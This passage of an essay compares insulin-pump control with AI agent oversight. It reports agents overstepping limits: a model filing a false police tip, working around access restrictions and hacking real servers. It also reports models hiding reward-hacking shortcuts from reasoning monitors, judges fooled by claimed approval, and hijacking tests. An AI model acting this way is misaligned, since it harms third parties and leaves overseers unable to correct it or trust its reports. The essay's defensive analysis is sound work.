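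An insulin controller gets some steps wrong every night. It still works because its errors are small and each new glucose reading shows how far the wearer is from target, whatever caused the gap. But an agent that misreads an instruction at step 3 may do the next 97 steps correctly on the wrong project, and its later test results will tend to confirm that those steps went well.

### A false tip to the police

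On July 18, 2026, an AI model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had assigned the model, its Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the model submitted a form indicating that it might have information about a case.

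None of the quick signals revealed the mistake. The form worked, so there was no error message. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, which prevented any harm but also meant that nobody complained. Anthropic's records presumably contained the submission from the first day, but *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a report that the company discovered it only after more than two months. Anthropic told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. That was 81 days after the tip, long enough for a glucose monitor that reports every five minutes to send its controller about 23,000 readings.

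Two days later, the company published a fuller account of such behavior. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the cases into four kinds:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on someone's server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own web tool

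Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. That seems fair for the false tip, but only because the website's spam filter caught it. Anthropic never received the filter's result, so the feedback loop stayed open.

Most of the cases involve what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping". This differs from a late signal. In the web-tool cases, for example, the limit took effect when it should have, but the model looked for another route. An insulin controller has a fixed rule for responding to a high reading, while an agent has to interpret an error message and can treat "access denied" as a problem to solve. Anthropic said it was changing its training to make this less likely. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all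 internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company also cut web access in all its internal tests. Cutting access reduces the actions available to the agent but doesn't make the feedback any faster.

A month earlier, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) had shown how long a problem can sit unread in the logs. It covers four occasions on which Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The models were working from false information about their surroundings, like a controller with a faulty sensor.

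Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. One of those contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which was discovered only in August, while staff were gathering transcripts for an outside evaluator. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

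That result is reassuring, since such incidents were rare. It also shows that logs can cover nearly everything and still provide almost no feedback until someone knows what to look for. At this volume, only a model can read most of the logs. The reviewer here was from the same family as the models under review, so it may share some of their blind spots.

### Signals that an agent can change

An insulin controller cannot edit its sensor. Its only output is a dose, so it can change a reading only by changing the glucose under the wearer's skin, which is roughly what it is meant to do. The Libre 3 recall shows that an independent sensor can still be wrong, but that fault came from manufacturing and was unrelated to any controller's objective.

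A coding agent with a shell can often rewrite the tests that check its work or delete the log of what it did. Developers can prevent much of this by keeping the tests and logs where the agent has no write permission, using the same kind of isolated environment that limits its other actions. They can't protect the agent's own account of its work this way, because the agent writes it.

That is unfortunate, because the account is the only signal that includes reasons. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that in one training run Google accidentally penalized a model whenever its reasoning mentioned such a shortcut. The company gives the outcome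 as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports that, over the course of the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26 percent more common. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

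If the 26 percent rise applies to the shortcuts themselves, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model did not mention rose from 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Someone monitoring the run by counting suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

The run was small, and Google didn't use it for any released model. But the penalty does seem to be the cause, because in a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. Hiding the reasoning from the grader may not be enough for every model, however. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning than any model current in October 2026. Nobody knew this when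 Google released it, because the test for this ability didn't exist yet.

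## How was success measured, and can an agent's work be scored as well?

In Google's training run, the count of suspicious words fell while the shortcuts became more common. Any single measure can stop tracking what it was meant to measure. Doctors who judge insulin dosing reduce this risk by using several measures that fail in different ways.

### What doctors measure

The main measure of success is time in range, the share of the day a patient's glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. An international panel agreed in 2019 that most adults with type 1 diabetes should aim for more than 70 percent, or about 17 hours a day. Royston and colleagues report that hybrid closed-loop systems raised time in range by an average of 7 to 15 percentage points in randomized trials, or roughly two to three and a half hours a day.

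Time in range counts all readings outside the band equally, so 185 mg/dL counts the same as 400, and 65 the same as 35. Doctors therefore also track time below 54 mg/dL, where low glucose needs immediate treatment. The panel's limit for most adults was 1 percent of the day, or about 14 minutes.

HbA1c is a laboratory test that estimates average glucose over the previous two or three months by measuring the share of hemoglobin in red blood cells that has glucose attached. The usual target is below 7 percent, which corresponds to an average of about 154 mg/dL. Royston and colleagues note that only about a quarter of people with type 1 diabetes in the United States and Europe reach this target without significant hypoglycemia.

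An average doesn't show how much glucose varies. Someone whose glucose stays at 154 all day has the same average as someone who spends half the day at 54 and half at 254, although the first is always in range and the second never is. But HbA1c, unlike time in range, doesn't depend on the sensor. If a sensor reads too high and the controller gives too much insulin as a result, the blood test will come back lower than the controller's data predict.

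Finally, investigators count the events everyone is trying to prevent: ketoacidosis and severe hypoglycemia (an episode in which the person needs someone else's help to recover). These are rare, so a trial can't measure their rates precisely. If a trial covers 100 patient-years with no events, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per 100 patient-years. For severe hypoglycemia, time below 54 mg/dL is a useful proxy because it is common enough to measure in a small trial, and glucose has to fall through that range before it is low enough to cause a seizure.

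These measures are persuasive partly because specialists agreed on them before the trials that used them, so a manufacturer couldn't pick whichever result looked best afterward. The sensor also records glucose continuously, including at night and on bad days, and the numbers have a known connection to later health. The Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, which reported in 1993, followed 1,441 people for an average of six and a half years. Those who kept HbA1c near 7 percent developed much less eye, kidney and nerve damage than those who stayed near 9. They also had about three times as many episodes of severe hypoglycemia, which is why no one judges insulin dosing by average glucose alone. Kovatchev's *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes* describes the resulting task as a well-formulated optimization problem in which glucose must be kept under strict control without increasing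 the risk of hypoglycemia.

### Why the new roadmap doesn't rely on glucose alone

As Isaacs describes it, the October 2026 roadmap for fully closed loops, by Marks and colleagues, replaces the usual band with a tighter one, 70 to 140 mg/dL, because newer evidence links time in that band more closely to damage in small blood vessels. The roadmap doesn't prescribe any technology, so a system may use machine learning or a second hormone but has to meet the same standard.

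| Class | Time between 70 and 140 mg/dL | Hours a day | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Over 50% | 12 | None |
| 2 | Over 70% | 16.8 | None |
| 1 | Over 90% | 21.6 | None |
| 1a | Over 90% | 21.6 | 30 minutes of moderate exercise with no time below 54 mg/dL |

Class 3 roughly matches the older target of 70 percent in the wider band. Close Concerns' *ATTD 2026 Day #4 Highlights* (2026) gives preliminary figures for one current system, the twiist pump with an implanted Eversense sensor. Its users spent 77 percent of the time in the wider band and 54 percent in the tighter one. That is just enough for Class 3 on this measure, but hybrid systems like this one reach such figures with users announcing their meals, and the roadmap's classes are for systems that don't need those announcements.

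Every class also has to keep time below 54 under 1 percent. This is a separate requirement, so a system can't compensate for more lows with better results elsewhere. If the roadmap had instead scored systems on time in the tighter band minus time below 54, a system could gain 10 percentage points in the band, spend another 5 percent of the day (72 minutes) dangerously low, and still score higher.

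Outcomes that patients report count as much as the glucose figures. Among people who started with poor scores, a trial has to show meaningful improvement in quality of life and in diabetes distress, the emotional strain of managing the disease. People who were already doing well must not get worse.

The roadmap gives a practical reason not to judge a system by glucose readings alone. A company could run its trial on highly engaged volunteers who eat few carbohydrates, and the system would produce excellent readings without being tested on ordinary meals. The roadmap therefore also requires representative participants. Even then, glucose readings don't show how much effort a patient put in. If a woman gets to 90 percent by waking up for alarms and avoiding restaurants, her readings look the same as those of someone who left everything to the pump.

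### How developers score agents

Developers mostly score agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of automatically graded tasks. SWE-bench Verified, one of the best known for coding, takes real problems from open-source projects and runs tests on the agent's solution. Like time in range, a benchmark score is quick to produce, and everyone can agree beforehand to use it as the measure.

The tests are less closely tied to the real goal. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, which evaluates what AI models can do, compares the tests with the judgment of people who maintain the software. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, even after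 METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions.

The agents in that study date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and they had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer would. METR doesn't treat the result as a basic limit on what agents can do, but the gap between the quick measure and the slower, more trustworthy one is large. In diabetes, time in range is the quicker measure and HbA1c the slower one, and they usually agree fairly well.

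Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that programmers often wrote a benchmark's tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a correct solution that works differently. A benchmark score can therefore be too high or too low, and the error may differ from task to task.

People can judge the finished work instead. The Remote Labor Index uses 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work, and count the project as automated if the agent's work is at least as good. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the best score had risen from 2.5 percent at launch to 16.1 percent, achieved by Claude Fable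 5. Anthropic has released newer models since then.

This is much closer to what a client cares about, but it needs a professional's version of every project and a person to compare it with the agent's. A company that uses an agent to avoid paying a professional won't have that version. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, add that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score wouldn't mean that agents could do a whole job in such a field.

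### Getting it right every time

A glucose monitor worn for two weeks collects about 4,000 readings, so a controller that works well only on some nights will have a mediocre time in range. Many agent benchmarks run each task once and report the average, which doesn't show whether an agent that succeeded at a task would succeed at it again.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters with a benchmark of 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and a model passes a group only if it answers each variant correctly four times out of four, for 16 correct answers in total. The five best of 18 models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, but passed only 86 percent of groups on average.

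Requiring models to be right every time widened the gaps between them. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points when every try had to be right.

If the best model's errors were random, its single-try score of 97.8 percent would give

$$0.978^{16} \approx 0.70$$

It actually scored 92.4 percent. Most of its errors are on a few questions that it gets wrong nearly every time, so fewer groups contain an error. Such errors are also easier to find in testing. A single run will reveal an error that always happens, but has a 90 percent chance of missing one that happens one time in ten. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

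These results don't show that people are more consistent. Individual volunteers answered 90.8 percent of the original questions correctly, less than the best models did, and nobody asked them the same question 16 times. The questions also involve no tools and only one reply, so they don't measure how an agent performs over a long task.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, did test agents. They ran 15 models on two benchmarks, one simulating an airline's customer service and one made up of open-ended research tasks, and repeated each task five times. They defined twelve measures in four groups: consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability and safety. For one of them, outcome consistency, they score each task by the share $p$ of runs in which the agent completed it, and then average the scores:

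$$\text{task score} = (2p - 1)^2$$

A task scores 1 for consistency if the agent always completes it or always fails it, and 0.36 if the agent completes it in four runs out of five. An insulin pump that never delivered any insulin would also score 1, so the score is useful only alongside accuracy.

Over the about 24 months in which the models came out, they became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely on the open-ended tasks. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the latest, and progress may have sped up since. On *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Fable 5.1 passed 49.7 percent of the groups and its successor, Fable 5.2, passed 73.7 percent.

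Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1 percent would still have an excellent average. They treat safety as a separate hard constraint, much as the diabetes roadmap treats time below 54. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also stresses that most agent failures are harmless while a few are catastrophic, and recommends measuring everything an agent does during a task as well as the final result.

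Agents have no equivalent of time below 54, a common and measurable event on the way to a rare disaster. Rule violations are the nearest thing. In the customer service tests, the most common kind was a wrong charge or refund, and serious violations were rare. But a small refund error isn't an early stage of leaking a customer's data the way a reading of 50 is an early stage of a seizure. Without such a sign, testers have to wait for the disaster itself. To be 95 percent confident that an agent causes a disaster in fewer than 1 in 1,000 jobs, they would need about 3,000 jobs in a row without one.

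They would also need tasks of realistic length. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that every model succeeded less often as tasks got longer, except on tasks that were trivial for it. An agent that looks fine at 8 steps can fail almost every time at 32. An insulin controller, by contrast, repeats the same short cycle for as long as someone wears it, so a good month is reasonable evidence that the next will be good too.

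Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organizations require minimum scores before they move an agent from a pilot to real use, with stricter requirements for agents that act without review. They leave each organization to set the minimum scores. They point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts without review.

### When a simulated insulin controller pursued the wrong goal

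A measure becomes riskier when a system learns to maximize it. Insulin dosing is a standard example in research on reward hacking because researchers already had a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes that the FDA had accepted for research. In these studies, software chooses a dose every five minutes, receives a numerical reward and learns which doses bring higher rewards.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, rewarded the learner for keeping the patient's glucose risk low, but judged it by the total cost of treatment to a patient with little money. Larger neural networks reduced the risk of hypoglycemia more than smaller ones, but also gave more insulin. With insulin at \$0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at \$1,350, an extra 4,200 units must prevent at least one visit to pay for themselves. The extra insulin didn't prevent enough visits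 to cover its cost, so the larger networks' treatment was more expensive overall.

Most doctors would probably prefer the larger networks' treatment. The learner did what it was rewarded for, and the result counts as a failure only because the researchers chose cost as the true goal.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained software to dose insulin for simulated patients. The software was rewarded mainly for spending less on insulin, while the true goal was the patients' health. As long as it dosed like an ordinary controller, the reward and the patients' health tended to rise and fall together, so cost seemed a reasonable stand-in for health. Once the software learned to maximize the reward, it cut back on insulin, and the patients' glucose ended up far outside the healthy range.

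Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking by comparison with a base policy, meaning some existing way of doing the task. Here it was a copy of a proportional-integral-derivative controller. If $J(\pi, R)$ is the average true reward that a policy $\pi$ earns, hacking has occurred when a policy trained on the stand-in reward does worse than the base policy on the true one:

$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)$$

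Keeping each dose close to what the base policy would give prevented most of the harm in their tests, but it never made the simulated patients better off than the base policy did, because small differences add up. A learner that gives 0.02 units less than usual in every cycle withholds almost 6 units a day, and the patient's glucose drifts to levels that would be rare under the base policy.

Their remedy instead compares where the two policies end up. Let $\mu_\pi$ describe how often policy $\pi$ reaches each combination of patient state and dose. The learner then maximizes the stand-in reward $\tilde{R}$ minus a penalty:

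$$J(\pi, \tilde{R}) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}})}$$

The $\chi^2$ term measures how much the two patterns differ, and it grows very quickly when the learner reaches situations that are rare under the base policy. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

| What guided the dosing | Health risk to simulated patients (thousands, lower is better) |
|---|---|
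| Base policy | 72.6 |
| Stand-in reward alone | 599.0 |
| Stand-in reward, with a penalty for unusual doses | 74.8 |
| Stand-in reward, with a penalty for unusual combinations of state and dose | 47.6 |
| True health goal | 43.4 |

The learner trained on the stand-in alone did about eight times worse than the base policy. With the proposed penalty, it did clearly better than the base policy and got most of the way to the result of training directly on health.

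These results are for the best value of $\lambda$, which Laidlaw and colleagues identified using the true health measure. A developer who had that measure during training could train on it directly. The choice of $\lambda$ matters because the weakest and strongest penalties they tried both left patients worse off than the base policy did.

They also tested the idea on a language model, using a small model of human preferences as the stand-in and a larger one as the true goal. Training on the stand-in alone cut the true score from 16.37 to 9.16, while training with the penalty raised it slightly, to 16.94. That test covered single replies. For an agent with many tools, it is much less clear which existing behavior should serve as the base policy, especially if people want the agent to find solutions nobody has tried.

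### Which agent work has a comparable measure

Some agent work can be scored about as well as insulin dosing. If an agent keeps a website running, the company can track the share of requests the site answers within, say, 200 milliseconds, and set a separate limit on the error rate. Both measures update constantly, and the company can record them on a system that the agent can't edit. Mathematical proofs can be scored even better in one respect, because proof-checking software examines every step, but someone still has to check that the agent proved the intended statement.

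| Agent work | Closest equivalent to time in range | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a website running | Share of requests answered in time, with a limit on errors | A fast reply can have the wrong content |
| Proving a stated theorem | Acceptance by proof-checking software | The formal statement may not match the intended one |
| Issuing refunds | Share of refunds that match company rules and records | The rules don't settle unusual cases |
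| Fixing software bugs | Share of tests passed | Tests miss much of what maintainers care about |
| Graphic design | Expert comparison with professional work | Slow, expensive and partly a matter of taste |
| Negotiation or business strategy | Results months later | Many other things affect the results |

For the first three rows, people can set a measure in advance and easily check every piece of work against it. For the last two, the only trustworthy judgment comes late or takes nearly as much effort as the work itself. Bug fixing is in between, and better tests could bring it closer to the first three. A general-purpose agent may do work from every row in one afternoon, so a single score for the agent means little, and whoever delegates to it needs a measure for each kind of job.

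People also have to use the measure they have. Speed is as easy to measure as glucose, yet *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that software projects often accepted coding agents' attempts to make programs faster without good evidence that they had worked. Of 30 accepted changes, 18 delivered the improvement by the study's criterion, and 9 made no significant difference or slowed the program down. Of the 28 accepted changes that came with tests, 17 had tests that also passed on the old code.

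## How do hard dose limits work, and what would be capped for an agent?

A hard limit caps how much insulin the pump can deliver in the next few minutes, even when the algorithm that chooses the dose is wrong. It applies before the insulin is delivered, while measures such as time in range assess a controller's dosing only after the insulin has acted.

The FDA recommends that manufacturers consider such limits and gives four examples, noting that they won't all suit every device:

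- Upper and lower bounds on delivery. A machine that mixes oxygen with anesthetic gas, for instance, should never let the oxygen fall below 21 percent, the share in ordinary air.
- The total delivered over time, including anything the body has not yet responded to.
- The rate of change. A controller that swings between no insulin and a large dose can make the patient's glucose swing too.
- Overshoot and undershoot, meaning how far the patient's measurement may go past its target. If a controller brings glucose down from 250 mg/dL toward 110, a low point of 100 is probably fine and a low point of 50 is not.

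Software can enforce delivery limits directly because it controls the pump. Overshoot happens in the patient's body, so manufacturers have to design for it and then show in testing that the device stays within bounds.

### Counting insulin that has not acted yet

For insulin, the limit on the total matters most, because doses add up. To apply it, the software needs a running figure for insulin on board. It takes every past dose $u_i$, given at time $t_i$, and multiplies it by the fraction $w$ that is still active:

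$$\text{IOB}(t) = \sum_i u_i\, w(t - t_i)$$

The fraction starts at 1 and falls to 0 as the insulin is used up. If the cap is $C$, the pump delivers whichever is smaller, the dose the controller requested or the room left under the cap:

$$u_{\text{delivered}} = \min\big(u_{\text{requested}},\ \max(0,\ C - \text{IOB})\big)$$

Suppose active insulin is capped at 5 units and insulin fades in a straight line over five hours. The wearer had 3 units two hours ago, of which 60 percent, or 1.8 units, is still active. She had another unit one hour ago, of which 0.8 is active. That makes 2.6 active units and leaves room for 2.4. If the controller requests 4 units, the pump gives 2.4. A maximum of 4 units per dose would have allowed the whole request, and then another 4 units five minutes later.

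The calculated amount of active insulin depends on how long the software assumes insulin lasts. If someone sets the duration to three hours when it is five, the same two doses appear to leave only 1.7 units active. The pump then allows another 3.3 units, and the true amount on board rises to 5.9, above the 5-unit cap. In *Interval Safety Layer Coupled With an Impulsive MPC for Artificial Pancreas*, Villa-Tamayo, García-Jaramillo and colleagues (2022) note that clinicians and pump users often choose an unsuitable duration, and cite evidence that absorption varies by 10 to 30 percent within one person. The cap therefore strictly limits only the software's estimate of active insulin, which can be lower than the true amount.

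This error occurred in experiments on pigs. In *Full closed loop open‐source algorithm performance comparison in pigs with diabetes*, Lal, Maikawa and colleagues (2021) first assumed that insulin lasted two hours in the pigs, which clear it faster than people do. The pigs had more low glucose, so the researchers changed the setting to three hours.

One of the open-source systems in that study sets each small automatic dose to the smallest of three amounts: half an hour's worth of background insulin, half of the insulin the algorithm estimates is needed, and the room left under the insulin-on-board cap. If someone's background rate is 1 unit an hour, her estimated need is 2 units and she has room for 2.4, the three amounts are 0.5, 1 and 2.4, so she gets 0.5 units. The software then checks a new glucose reading before it gives any more.

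### Why a separate layer applies the limit

Some engineers build the cap into the controller's own calculation. In many other designs, the controller chooses a dose, which then passes through a separate safety layer. In Villa-Tamayo and colleagues' design, this layer multiplies the dose by a number between 0 and 1, so it can reduce or cancel the dose but never increase it.

Messori, Cobelli and Magni, in *Artificial Pancreas*, explain that finding the best dose subject to limits may take more computation than a portable device can do. They instead calculate the best dose without limits, then reduce it to the maximum if it is higher. This gives a slightly worse answer but takes very little computation. They also put a diagnostic module between the controller and the pump. The module predicts glucose with its own model, and if it predicts low glucose, it can reduce or stop the insulin and sound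 an alarm.

The larger advantage is that the layer doesn't have to share the controller's mistakes. If the sensor reads too high, the controller will request too much insulin. A fixed cap on insulin on board isn't affected by that error, because it uses only the pump's record of past doses and an assumption about how fast insulin fades. The rule is also short enough to check by hand, and it stays the same when an engineer replaces the controller. *Dynamic Rule-Based Algorithm to Tune Insulin-on-Board Constraints* (Bertachi, Biagi and colleagues, 2020) describes a layer that can be added to any control algorithm. This layer works less directly, by raising the glucose target whenever insulin on board exceeds the cap, so the controller requests less.

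Designers often give up some of this independence to get better control. In *Zone-MPC Automated Insulin Delivery Algorithm Tuned for Pregnancy*, the limit on insulin on board depends on the current glucose reading. The limit is the gap between that reading and a reference level, divided by how far one unit of insulin lowers glucose. For a woman at 165 mg/dL, with a reference of 110 and a drop of 50 per unit, the limit is 1.1 units. This is tighter and more sensible than a flat cap of 5. But if her sensor reads 225 when she is really at 165, the limit rises to 2.3 units while the controller is requesting too much insulin.

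### What a tight limit costs

A low cap prevents overdoses but also blocks some doses the patient needs. Bertachi and colleagues simulated two weeks of ordinary meals in virtual adults. Without a cap, the group had 112 daytime episodes of low glucose, and the typical patient spent 5.25 percent of the day above 180 mg/dL. With the tightest cap, the group had 4 episodes, but time above 180 rose to 9.09 percent. Most doctors would accept that trade, since an extra 40 minutes of moderately high glucose does far less harm than a seizure.

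A badly chosen cap can cost much more. Villa-Tamayo and colleagues varied their virtual patients' sensitivity to insulin over the day and compared three versions of the same controller:

| Limit on insulin on board | Time below 70 mg/dL | Time from 70 to 180 | Time above 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 83.8% | 2.4% |
| One rule at all times | 5.8% | 61.9% | 32.5% |
| A rule that adapts to the patient's current state | 0% | 92.7% | 6.3% |

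Some of these figures are means and others are medians, so the rows don't add up exactly. The single rule was too loose when patients were sensitive to insulin and too strict when they were resistant, so they had lows and long highs on the same day. The adaptive rule did better on both lows and highs, but only in simulation, and it relies on the glucose sensor to decide which limit to apply.

Ware, Wilinska and colleagues (2022) explain in *Safety of User-Initiated Intensification of Insulin Delivery Using Cambridge Hybrid Closed-Loop Algorithm* that built-in limits often stop a system from dealing with the unusually high glucose that comes with an illness or before a period. Users then give themselves extra insulin by hand and may overcorrect. A limit that is too strict can therefore push people towards a riskier way of getting the same result.

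The CamAPS FX system offers a middle option, a "Boost" setting that raises automatic insulin delivery by about 35 percent for a period the user chooses. The software keeps responding to glucose and ends the boost once glucose is back on target. In a study of 76 people who used it at home, time with low glucose (below 70 mg/dL) was about the same on days with Boost as on days without. Participants chose when to use Boost, so the study can't show how well it works.

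### Caps for a purchasing agent

Much of this carries over to an agent whose actions come in amounts. Consider an agent that buys supplies for an office. The company could set limits like these, and software outside the agent would enforce them:

| The FDA's example | For an insulin controller | For a purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Upper and lower bounds | No single dose above a set maximum | No order above $3,000 |
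| Total, including what has yet to act | At most 5 units on board | At most $5,000 in orders that nobody has checked |
| Rate of change | Delivery rises only gradually | At most ten orders an hour, and no week's spending more than double the last |
| Overshoot | How far glucose may fall below target | Stock at most 10 percent above the level the company wants |

The agent also handles information, so the company might let it read 200 supplier records a day, change 20 of them, and send no more than a megabyte of data outside the company. These limits apply to what an agent does, whatever model runs it, unlike the limits on model capability that some AI companies have proposed.

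The cap on unchecked orders is the closest counterpart to insulin on board. If order $i$ costs $c_i$ and $r_i$ is the share of it that nobody has yet received and checked, the amount pending is

$$P = \sum_i c_i\, r_i$$

Say the agent has placed three orders. Staff have received and checked \$1,800 of paper, so it no longer counts. Chairs worth \$2,200 are still on the way. Half of a \$1,500 order of monitors has arrived and passed inspection, so \$750 of it is still pending. The pending total is \$2,950, which leaves room for \$2,050 more. If the agent now tries to order \$2,600 of printers, the software blocks the order, even though it is below the \$3,000 maximum.

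Insulin wears off without anyone checking it, but an order counts toward the cap until a person confirms that it was right. If staff stop checking deliveries, the agent reaches the cap and stops buying. That would be a nuisance, but it limits how much the agent can buy before anyone knows whether its purchases are any good. The cap fails if the agent itself can mark deliveries as checked, or if busy staff mark them without opening the packages.

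Someone also has to choose what the cap counts. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, uses the example of a daily limit on transfers to any one recipient. If that limit is \$1,000 and there is no overall cap, an agent can send \$50,000 a day without breaking the rule by paying 50 recipients.

Trimming a request to fit a limit works less well for agents than for pumps. A patient who gets 2.4 units instead of 4 still gets part of the benefit, but an agent allowed to spend only four-fifths of a printer's price can't buy the printer. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a program that searches for a permitted action close to the one the agent requested. If an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent requests 70, the program can offer 40, provided the task allows a smaller amount. They tested it on 252 requests that their rules had blocked because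 of a particular value, such as an amount, and it found an acceptable alternative for 88 of them.

### Rules that run before each action

To enforce any of these caps, software has to check each action before it happens. *AgentSpec* (2025) introduced a language in which users write such rules, and a program that intercepts the agent at key steps to apply them. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) added rules about the order of actions.

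Sankar and colleagues' system shows how a check works in detail:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as a refund. The system intercepts the request and treats everything in it as unproven.
2. It looks up the relevant facts in the company's own records. If the agent writes that the customer has already agreed, that counts for nothing unless the records show it.
3. It applies the rules. At least one rule must permit the action, every requirement must hold, and no prohibition may apply. If information is missing, the system blocks the action.
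4. If the action passes, the system records it before carrying it out. An agent that gets no reply therefore can't issue the same refund twice while the result of the first attempt is unknown.

That last step does the same job as insulin on board because it counts an action as soon as the agent takes it, before the effect appears.

The researchers wrote the rules in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proved that the checker applies them correctly. They tested it with five small and mid-sized Qwen models on simulated customer service and on a set of attempts to hijack agents:

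| | Without the checker | With the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service tasks completed | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| Harmless tasks completed in the hijacking tests | 53.1% | 12.5% |
| Direct hijacking attempts that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Hijacking attempts hidden in data that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |

In customer service, agents carried out at least 33 forbidden actions without the checker and none with it, and completed about as many tasks either way. In the hijacking tests, the agents could read a customer's records but had no permission to change anything, so they failed most of the harmless tasks as well. Where those tasks needed no changes, as in telecom, the checker did not reduce the number completed. Strict permissions therefore caused most of the drop in completed tasks, much as a tight insulin cap leaves high glucose untreated.

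The proof covers only the rules that someone has formalized. A language model that reviewed the customer service sessions judged that 6.5 percent of them broke the company's written policy with the checker in place, compared with 9.7 percent without it. The reviewing model makes mistakes, but some of the violations it found with the checker in place are real, because parts of the policy were never turned into formal rules.

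Rules also have to be written in terms of actions that software can recognize. *Tether* (2026) gives the example of a rule against uploading a file copied from any server on a list. The rule can be exact if the agent has separate tools for copying and writing files, but only approximate if the agent has just a shell. Sankar and colleagues' checker blocks general shell commands because it can't determine what they will do.

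Ray distinguishes rules that software can enforce exactly from rules that depend on judgment. The first kind includes spending caps, quotas and "send nothing after the user withdraws permission". Enforcing a rule like "never email private data to an outsider" requires deciding whether a message contains private data, and only a fallible judge, usually another model, can do that.

Such judges can stop an agent from completing its tasks. In one of Ray's tests, a model checked the actions of a small agent over 949 runs. Successful attacks fell from 4.7 percent to 0.4 percent, but the judge blocked 78 percent of the agent's actions, and task success fell from 25.4 to 18.0 percent. A less strict judge blocked only 12 percent of actions but made no clear difference to how often attacks succeeded. Some attacks succeeded only when a judge was present, because blocking one action changes what the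 agent does next.

The wording of a request can also sway judges. When Ray added a short phrase claiming that an administrator had already approved the request, the share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of 11 judges. A spending cap avoids this problem because its arithmetic doesn't depend on how a request is worded.

### Actions that nobody can undo

Every insulin dose is irreversible, so controllers give small doses and check the result before giving more. Only a few of an agent's actions are irreversible, and those need stricter rules than the rest. A filter that looks only at language may miss them. *AgentTrust* (2026) points out that general content filters judge a command that deletes everything on a computer by the text around it and ignore that the deletion is permanent.

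One remedy is to require a person's approval before each irreversible action. The approval has to be specific, or an agent could get permission for a small deletion and use it for a large one. In Sankar and colleagues' system, a customer's confirmation covers one exact action, is valid only while the relevant records stay the same, and can be used only once.

Another option is to delay the action. Ray considers the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. Software that can only allow or block payments can't enforce this rule, because it can't recover a payment that is never confirmed, and blocking payments would also stop those that would have been confirmed. Software that can hold a payment until the confirmation arrives can enforce it. Email programs that wait 30 seconds before sending and systems that keep deleted files for a month also give feedback time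 to arrive before the action is final.

### When one action is enough

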